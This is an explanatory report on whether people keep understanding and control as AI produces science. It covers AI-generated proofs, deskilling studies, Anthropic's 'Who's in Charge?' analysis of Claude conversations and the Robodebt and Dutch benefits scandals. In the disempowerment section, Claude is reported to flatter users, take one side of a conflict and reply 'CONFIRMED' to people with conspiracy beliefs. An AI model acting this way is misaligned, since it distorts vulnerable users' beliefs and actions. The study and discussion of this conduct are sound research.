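A proof can be made much shorter and still not be understood. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that the short version proves the same theorems. It gives mathematicians far less to read, and Holtz's derivation builds on it. But on 30 November, Torres (2026) still described the proof in *No. 036* as one that no one understood.

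People can also learn from a machine that offers no written argument. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares AI-generated theories to the moves of chess engines, which players trust because the engines win, even when the best grandmasters can't explain them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to close part of this gap in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They studied AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself:

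1. They looked for patterns in the program's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected.
2. They kept patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, so that they would not simply rediscover known ideas.
3. They kept those that another neural network could learn from examples.
4. They gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and then tested them on new positions.

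All four grandmasters did better on the new positions. The study had only four players and no comparison group that simply practised, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts. A player can also choose a better move without being able to explain it, which makes the study stronger evidence that people can gain skill from AI than that they can gain comprehension. Because the researchers discarded concepts that the other network couldn't learn, the result does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could pick up.

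| AI result | What people had to study | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean, later 76,000 | An outline within days; no full human account of the main estimate by early December |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | An algorithm and a computer-checked proof | Simpler proofs within days |
| AlphaZero's chess | Selected positions and the program's moves | Better play by four grandmasters on new positions |

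People may just need more time to understand the Riemann proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had already made sense of an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, which says that the zeros stay at least a certain distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the full proof's ideas will take years.

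People also need a reason to work at understanding what AI produces. The science writer Bhattacharya argues in the Spectator that once AI has found a proof, people have less reason to look for a more illuminating one, because the prestige goes to whoever was first. McBurnett reports that the mathematician Terence Tao proposes giving more credit for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof instead of the first one.

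So far mathematicians have taken an interest in the Riemann proof. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, some are organising a joint project to extract a readable version, and hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it. But this was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and few AI results will attract as much interest.

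### Too many results to read

Even if every AI proof were easy to follow, there might be too many for anyone to follow them all. OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematics papers. If a specialist needed two weeks to understand each one (an invented figure), one person would need about 30 years to understand them all. Specialists would share the work, but they also have other things to do. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run Buzzard's basic tests on many of the papers with Lean code, although he expected the papers to pass. OpenAI had retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

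Other fields have the same problem. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it announced that from October each person could submit only two papers a month. It called this a stopgap, and its moderators complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). This isn't very surprising, since the cap doesn't limit how many people submit. One month is too short to judge the policy, and submissions might have risen faster without it. But even if the cap held submissions at 40,000 a month, readers would still have far more papers to deal with than two years before.

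Software developers also face a large increase in code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that was later reverted did not rise.

The unchanged revert rate is good evidence that people who produce twice as much code with AI do not produce worse code. It is weaker evidence that they understand the code. Developers revert a change when they notice that it causes trouble, so the rate does not count code that works but that nobody can explain. The number of faulty changes can also grow while the rate stays the same. If two in every hundred changes were faulty, a team that went from 100 changes a month to 200 would have four faulty ones to find instead of two. Unless the firm hired more reviewers or gave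 some of the reviewing to AI, each reviewer would have about half as much time per change.

Time alone can be enough for people to understand a hard proof, because the proof stays the same while they study it, but it isn't enough if new results keep arriving faster than people can absorb them. Better explanations would help with both difficulty and volume, but dealing with volume also requires people to choose what to leave unread.

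### Three reasons to value understanding

If AI can be right without people knowing why, people need a reason to value the explanation. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never gives its reasons. They say people should use the vaccines it designs, but nobody could explain why the vaccines worked or continue the work if the oracle disappeared. They give three reasons why this lack of understanding would be a loss.

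Understanding has instrumental value because people who understand a system can foresee, diagnose and fix its failures. AI that has been accurate so far may not stay accurate in a new area, and people need some way to check this that does not depend entirely on the AI. Human understanding matters less for establishing whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, because the proof checker Lean catches errors more reliably than human referees do. It matters much more for a new drug or a flood forecast. Lean can show that a conclusion follows from a model of a river, but not that the river behaves like the model.

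The intrinsic reason is that understanding how the world works is valuable in itself. This is probably the main reason to explain the Riemann proof, but it is also the easiest to reject. A taxpayer might enjoy reading about prime numbers and still prefer to spend public money on a hospital.

The third reason is self-government, though it hardly applies to results like a theorem about primes. A community can decide together what to do only if its members can contest the claims the decision depends on. Suppose an AI system advises a government on which towns to protect from flooding. Even if its forecasts are perfect, residents can't argue with its advice unless they can find out how it weighs the cost of a sea wall against the value of their homes.

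Heidari and Mohseni accept that the instrumental reason would matter less if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and shared human aims, but they think the other two reasons would matter just as much. They therefore intend their argument to hold even if AI becomes better than people at every core task of science.

### Lives, experts and the history of science

The most serious objection is that understanding takes time, and people can die during the delay. Suppose an AI system finds a drug that halves the deaths from some disease, and explaining how the drug works would take five years. Heidari and Mohseni would still allow the drug. As with lithium, doctors could use it once clinical trials showed that it worked, while researchers tried to explain how.

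This answers the objection only partly, as Heidari and Mohseni admit. Scientists who spend five years explaining one drug can't spend those years looking for the next. An explanation may also save lives, such as by showing which patients the drug would harm. But nobody can know beforehand whether it will, so funders would sometimes pay for understanding that turns out to have no practical use.

Another objection is that people already rely on experts, so relying on AI is nothing new. Heidari and Mohseni reply that people can question a human expert, such as the surveyor who values a house. In 1993, a referee's questions to Andrew Wiles exposed a gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he repaired it the next year with Richard Taylor. Alpöge has written that he "can't produce anything readable", so his colleagues can't question him in quite the same way.

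They can question Claude, though, and it might explain much of the proof well. Heidari and Mohseni don't object to this, provided that people end up understanding the argument themselves. They deny that the AI's own understanding would be enough, even if AI systems joined the scientific community, because understanding lets a society govern itself only when people have it. This will not convince someone who just wants correct results.

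Scientists have also always lost some understanding. Few, for example, could do by hand what their statistical software does. But other people usually still had that knowledge. Heidari and Mohseni add that earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results. AI can carry out the whole research cycle, including the criticism that would otherwise catch its mistakes.

They compare this to the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by using a computer to check more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued over whether this counted as a proof, but came to accept it, partly because people had designed the strategy and understood the program. The Riemann proof is harder to classify because people understand the programs that checked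 it and the outline of its strategy, but not yet why its central estimate holds. The four-colour theorem therefore gives some reason for hope, but it doesn't show that every AI proof will turn out the same way.

### A test for delegating research

Heidari and Mohseni turn their argument into a two-part test. Under the first part, human understanding, researchers should delegate a task to AI only if their community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so. Under the second, human direction, accountable people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

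Heidari and Mohseni argue that people should choose research questions themselves, even if an AI that knew their values perfectly could choose better ones. They compare this to an election. Even if a computer could predict the winner with certainty, the prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that collects public preferences and proposes research priorities, as long as people can reject its proposals.

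The test allows a lot of delegation in some parts of research and little in others:

| Task | What AI may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest and rank possibilities | A named researcher answers for the choice |
| Choosing a method | Propose and criticise methods | Researchers adopt only methods they understand |
| Doing the study | Depends on the field: search the literature, but not replace an ethnographer | The parts of the work that produce understanding |
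| Checking results | Most of the work, including fixing routine errors | An understanding of any error that changes a result |
| Interpreting results | Offer other readings | The final judgement |
| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references | A named reviewer judges the central argument |

Nobody can see whether a researcher thought about her results before asking a chatbot. Heidari and Mohseni therefore prefer to test understanding in settings where universities and journals already do so, such as oral examinations, talks and replies to reviewers. A researcher passes if she can defend her conclusion without AI, whatever tools she used to reach it.

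AI companies will often produce findings faster than anyone can explain them, whatever universities decide. For findings that people have verified but do not yet understand, Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules:

- **Labelling:** authors who publish a result found by AI say whether anyone understands why it is true.
- **Dependence:** an argument that relies on such a result says so.
- **Building understanding:** funders pay for the work of explaining these results, and universities give credit for it.
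- **Priority:** researchers first explain the findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those on which many others depend, and those that affect what people decide to pursue.

Under these rules, a mathematician could immediately use the Riemann hypothesis in a new proof, provided she noted that nobody could yet fully explain it. Explaining the hypothesis would also be a high priority, because so many theorems rely on it. Most of OpenAI's 722 papers would have to wait for an explanation, and some would probably never get one. Researchers could at least see from the labels how much of their field's knowledge they could no longer explain.

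In an emergency, researchers could temporarily let AI both run and interpret a study without understanding it themselves. Heidari and Mohseni would allow this only if the stakes were exceptional, the affected people or their representatives had agreed to it democratically, the researchers disclosed it, and the results got priority for later explanation. People would still decide which questions to ask. In a fast-moving epidemic, it could be hard to get democratic agreement in time unless a legislature had agreed on the conditions beforehand.

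Under this scheme, beginners would produce less because they would do parts of their research without AI until they were competent. Supervisors would spend more time teaching and publish fewer papers. To protect the time of human reviewers, journals would have to limit how many papers each author could submit, much as arXiv now does. A university that adopted the scheme would look less productive than one that didn't, which is why Heidari and Mohseni also want employers and funders to stop rewarding the number of publications. They acknowledge that AI companies would not be bound by a scientific community's norms.

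Explaining AI results also takes trained people, and there may be fewer of them in future. Jeannot warns that if AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions may hire fewer students and buy more computing power. Output would rise at first, but a shortage would appear a generation later, when hardly anyone in a field had learned how to explain a result or correct an AI system.

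## Do people who rely on AI lose skill or judgement?

A shortage of people who can explain or correct AI results might take a generation to appear, but researchers can already look for smaller changes in individuals. Some have searched chatbot conversations for signs that users let the AI judge for them. Others have given people AI help, then tested them without it. These tests measure deskilling, the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task.

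### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

The largest study of everyday use is *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study counts people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Anthropic illustrates this with someone who asks Claude about a troubled relationship:

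- **Distorted beliefs:** Claude agrees without question that the partner is manipulative, having heard only one side.
- **Distorted value judgements:** Claude tells the user to put self-protection ahead of communication, although the user cares more about communication.
- **Distorted actions:** Claude drafts a confrontational message, and the user sends it unchanged and later regrets it.

This is narrower than a loss of agency. The person who sends Claude's message may still be perfectly able to write her own.

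The researchers could not see what users truly valued or what they did after closing the chat, so they mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to distortion. A small AI model first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Asking "should I send this now?" would count as mild potential for distorted actions, while handing over many decisions in several areas of life would count as severe.

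More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's on a four-level scale. That is a loose standard, since a model that rated every moderate case as severe would also meet it.

Anthropic gives the results as one case in so many conversations. Converted to cases per million, they are roughly:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 17,000 | 4,100 | 770 |
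| Distorted value judgements | 14,000 | 4,800 | 480 |
| Distorted actions | 21,000 | 8,800 | 170 |

At most about 1,400 conversations in a million would be severe, even if none fell into two rows. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user who wrote "it wasn't me" after sending a message Claude had drafted. They found about 480 such cases per million for beliefs, 180 for actions and none for value judgements. The true numbers may be higher, because people who regret a message have little reason to tell the chatbot. But the study has no comparison group, and some of these users might have sent an equally regrettable message on a friend's advice.

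The risk varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Users typically asked Claude what to do or whether they were right, and Claude seldom pushed them into anything. It gave them the direction or agreement they wanted, sometimes with replies like "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that strangers were conspiring against them.

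### What users thought of these conversations

Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted someone else's judgement. Users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving good ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

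This is a problem for companies that train models on user ratings. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing its highest-scoring answers did not much change the rate of such replies. So this model did not favour these replies as strongly as the raw ratings might suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

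In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise. But people choose which conversations to rate. As models make fewer plain mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, and emotional conversations make up a larger share of those rated. The trend is therefore weak evidence that Claude's users in general were losing judgement.

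### Teams that outcompete people working alone

*Who's in Charge?* links these conversations to gradual disempowerment through competition. People will compete with others who use AI before they have to compete with AI systems that work alone. If the people using AI are more efficient, they could win even when their work reflects human values less well than unaided work would.

Suppose two consultants advise towns on new housing. One writes her own reports. The other accepts AI drafts almost unchanged and charges a third of the price, so most towns hire him. If the drafts favor parking over playgrounds more than he would have, the country ends up with fewer playgrounds, although no consultant or town wanted that.

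For this to matter across a society, the drafts would have to be skewed in the same direction, because otherwise their errors would tend to cancel out. The uniform changes that AI models made to student essays suggest that this can happen. Clients would also have to overlook the problem or not mind it. Distortion would also have to be common in paid work, but the study offers little evidence of that. It found the highest rates in people's private lives and a rate of only about 1.2 per cent in business and finance. The low figures for technical work are harder to interpret, because the researchers filtered out most purely technical requests, assuming they were irrelevant.

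### Accepting wrong advice

At work, people may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors who use AI, includes a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works.

In that trial, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those who saw unaltered suggestions. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. The planted error rate of 50 per cent was also much higher than most doctors would tolerate for long.

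Doctors can also trust AI too little. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Automation bias doesn't have to make overall results worse. Suppose a doctor is right in 85 cases out of 100 and her software in 95. If she accepts everything the software suggests, she will make ten fewer mistakes but no longer catch any of the software's five. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. But if all clinics use the same software, they will miss the same cases, whereas a second doctor might have caught some of a colleague's mistakes.

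### Programmers who learned with an assistant

Automation bias can affect people who still have the skill to check. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people using AI acquire that skill in the first place. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

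The programmers who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin give this as a 17 per cent difference, though 4.15 is closer to 15 per cent of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which makes sense because the typical programmer without AI had to fix three errors during the tasks, compared with only one encountered by the typical programmer with AI.

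The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. However, everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
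| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

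The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more eager to learn. The experiment took about an hour, so it doesn't show whether the others would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which need less human involvement than a chat assistant, but they did not test any.

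### Students who lost access to AI

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a larger experiment, in which the researchers controlled how the AI behaved. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third group had no AI.

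During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 per cent and the hint version by 127 per cent. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had a chatbot, while those who had used the hint version did about as well as students who had never had one. The hints prevented most of the harm, but with both versions, practice scores greatly overstated how much students had learned.

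Trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern, according to *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026). People did better while they had AI, then did worse and gave up more often when working alone. The 61 per cent who mainly asked for solutions did worse than on their earlier test, while the 27 per cent who asked for hints and clarification improved. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that how people used AI made the difference, because the two groups started with similar scores. But people with equal scores can differ in how much they want to learn. The Turkish experiment is better evidence because the students did not choose which version they got.

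### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Experienced professionals face a different risk, because they already have a skill to lose. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in about the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

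Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it.

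Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the records did not capture. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved before it was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. In randomised trials such software usually raises the rate by about 8 percentage points, so the low figure is consistent with a change in the patients. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, because doctors in them did worse than usual when it was off.

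Later research has been more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the period with AI and 27.2 per cent after it, which is not a significant change. The study can't rule out a modest decline, but it gives no sign of a drop as large as the Polish one.

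The less experienced Norwegian doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they used the software. After they stopped, their rate was 36.3 per cent, but this was not significantly higher than before they used it once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctors had performed the examinations. Some of these doctors also performed very few examinations in the last phase.

### When AI left people better at the task

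Some studies found lasting improvement. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues (2025), which followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. The doctors' unaided performance did not decline, and it improved among those who were already good at finding adenomas. Those who started with low detection rates did not improve significantly. The team included developers of the AI software, so an independent repeat would be useful.

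Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later, independent colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. But the researchers compared only six doctors, using past records.

Colonoscopy software may harm skill less than a chatbot does because the doctor still has to guide the instrument, look at the bowel wall and decide whether a marked spot is really a growth. She also learns at once when the software marks something she missed. A programmer who pastes in a chatbot's finished answer gets no such practice or correction. Like the doctor, the chess grandmasters who improved after studying AlphaZero's moves had to work out the new positions themselves.

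The studies of learners suggest that it helps if an AI tutor gives a hint before an answer, as in the Turkish schools, or explains the code it writes. Kuhn and colleagues also cite large-scale evidence from Ates (2026) that an AI can prepare learners better for later work without AI by prompting them to reflect than by giving them direct feedback. These features make the help slower and more tiring to use, so people in a hurry may switch them off.

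### Skills that people may no longer need

Some losses of skill aren't worth preventing. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, point out that people have always handed mental work to tools, from writing to computers, and often moved on to other kinds of thinking. They worry about unstructured delegation, in which people set no limits and also hand over the evaluation of results. Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction in their quiz, which tested the skills needed to supervise AI-written code. They left out questions that required writing code because programmers can easily fix syntax errors with AI or a web search.

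Even those skills may matter less as agents take over checking too. If an AI system finds errors better than any programmer, a firm loses little in ordinary work when its staff forget how to do it, but it loses more if the system fails or someone needs to check the system independently. Similarly, patients at a clinic that always uses software care mainly about how well the doctor and software perform together, though the doctor's unaided skill matters to them if the software goes down.

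### From individuals to a society

Even a large and lasting loss of skill in many individuals would not show that a society was losing control of its institutions. A country can still have enough engineers who can run the power grid by hand, even if most people who once knew how have forgotten. For a loss of skill to weaken that control, the skill must also be one that people use to steer or correct something. Someone who lets Claude write a break-up message may regret it for years, but this doesn't make any institution harder to govern.

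A society could also lose control while its members stayed as capable as ever. If firms no longer needed human workers, those workers could be skilled and clear-headed and still have no influence. *Who's in Charge?* says that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of the distortion it measures.

The individual studies matter most when the people affected are supposed to catch mistakes, like the loan officer who approves a hundred decisions at once. Researchers know little about how many such people are losing their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. AI companies' usage data cover millions of people, but don't show what those people can do without AI. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

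Regular tests without AI could help fill this gap, for example as part of renewing a professional licence. These tests would need supervision. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter still did, despite a stricter warning.

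## What does weakened human control look like in institutions?

Tests of individual professionals show only part of the problem, because an institution can keep making a mistake that many of its staff know about. Two welfare scandals, in Australia and the Netherlands, are unusually well documented because official inquiries established who had known what. In both cases people gave the orders, and the software was much simpler than today's AI.

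### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, nicknamed Robodebt, to reclaim benefits from people who seemed to have under-reported their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the procedure:

1. The system took a person's income for a whole year from tax records.
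2. It spread that income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared this average with the wages the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they could not, the agency demanded money back.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no wages for the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year, so the system would calculate that she had failed to report A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Fewer than one in ten of the department's clients had them, according to the department's own data, as reported in *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026), a lecture by a former member of the tribunal that heard welfare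 appeals.

Robodebt required no AI. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, found that it was "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its specified actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

Officials at the Department of Human Services designed the scheme in late 2014 and early 2015. The Department of Social Services had advised that this use of averaging was unlawful. A cabinet committee with formal authority over the scheme approved it in March 2015 without the facts it most needed, because the proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the proposal.

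People outside the department could soon see the error. By Christmas 2016 the system was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Some recipients appealed, and tribunal members began to rule against averaging. In March 2017 Carney gave the first of five rulings explaining why the scheme was unlawful, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

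The government neither appealed nor changed the system. It could ignore the tribunal because hearings at this level were private, while an appeal to the next level would have made the rulings public, according to the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023). The university counts 220 rulings against the scheme, while the royal commission counted at least 424, according to the Department of Social Services. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 rulings, but the commission found that it had not considered the relevant law in those cases, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

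*Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key ruling. She explained that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and her branch had 400 people. That is about 33 decisions per person, so the volume hardly explains why such an important one went unread.

Another safeguard failed in April 2017, when the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The scheme continued until the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke the law. By then people had begun to challenge their debts in the Federal Court.

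The judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021) put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. Carney gives a higher count of 526,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some victims went without food and some died by suicide. The settlement it reports, with A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, came more than six years after the scheme ended.

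In 2021, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. Later inquiries uncovered the deception by the two officials, though the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes the false accusations to an algorithm meant to catch cheats.

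The software was only partly to blame. The algorithm scored applications for risk, and officials then examined the ones it selected. Much of the harm came from how harshly the office treated the parents it caught. It demanded large sums over minor paperwork mistakes, as I-CONnect's *The Venice Commission and Transnational Constitutional Advice* describes. For years the highest administrative court accepted that a parent who could not account for a small part of the costs might have to repay a whole year's allowance.

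People inside the state saw the problem well before it ended. In 2017 a lawyer at the tax office advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but managers did not follow the advice. The National Ombudsman published a critical report the same year. The broadcaster RTL brought the scandal to public attention in 2018, and members of parliament kept demanding documents. In 2019 the court abandoned its strict reading of the law. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

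The Dutch parliament asked the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, why "the citizen was crushed in the middle" between the branches of the state. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), which quotes that phrase, concludes that all branches of government had failed, but that "eventually the rule of law mechanisms did work".

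Repairing the damage took longer than stopping it. By early 2024, more than 68,000 people had applied for compensation and 33,335 had qualified for an automatic payment of €30,000, DutchNews.nl reports. About 9,000 parents were later waiting for a committee to assess their further losses, according to a government letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen. The committee could handle about 900 cases a year, so the last parents would have waited about ten years. The government therefore offered fixed payments instead.

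The compensation scheme may also have paid people who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found at least 20,000 such recipients and found that officials had warned about the problem. The true number of victims is therefore uncertain.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
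|---|---|---|
| Who set the rule | Officials, with a cabinet committee's approval | Legislators, tax officials and judges |
| Who could see the error | Recipients, government lawyers, tribunal members | Parents, a tax-office lawyer, the Ombudsman |
| Who could stop it | The department, ministers, courts | The tax office, ministers, parliament, courts |
| How long it lasted | More than four years | More than a decade |
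| People harmed | About 433,000 to 526,000 | Tens of thousands; the number is disputed |

Chin and colleagues argue that controlling something requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. In both countries the sensing worked, since someone in government knew about the error years before the public did. The people who could intervene either did not learn of the error or did not act on it. Courts, journalists and parliaments restored control by making the error public.

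It helped that people could understand the error. A judge could explain in a paragraph why averaging was wrong, and a journalist could check it with a payslip. If a model with billions of parameters had produced the debts, outsiders could still have found individual false debts but would have struggled to show that hundreds of thousands shared the same fault.

### Automated penalties after Robodebt

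Australia's welfare system kept using software that did not comply with a change in the law. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss requirements, software can suspend a person's payments. Carney reports that in August 2025 the Ombudsman found that parliament had replaced a mandatory penalty with one that officials should decide on after considering the person's circumstances, but nobody had built this change into the system.

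The consultancy Deloitte could not confirm that any part of the system was lawful. In one quarter, the agency suspended payments to 194,670 of the 641,135 people subject to the rules. Only about 50 people a quarter lost their payments permanently, but the Ombudsman warned that even a short suspension could be "catastrophic" for someone with no savings. The software also counted a 28-day deadline from the wrong date, which put about 310,000 people at risk of having their payments cancelled.

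In this case, the legislature set a new goal but the software kept implementing the old one, whereas in Robodebt officials hid a rule that had been unlawful from the beginning. Chin and colleagues count the ability to reset goals as part of control. By that standard, parliament had lost some control over the penalties while keeping all its formal authority.

### Language models, a software minister and company supervisors

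Newer systems can also read documents and make recommendations about them. In early 2025 an engineer at the US Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, used a language model to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel. The news organisation ProPublica found that the program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and sometimes valued contracts worth thousands of dollars at $34 million each. Veterans Affairs said that staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. Whether that review gave staff control over the decisions depends on how much time they had and whether they read the rest of each contract.

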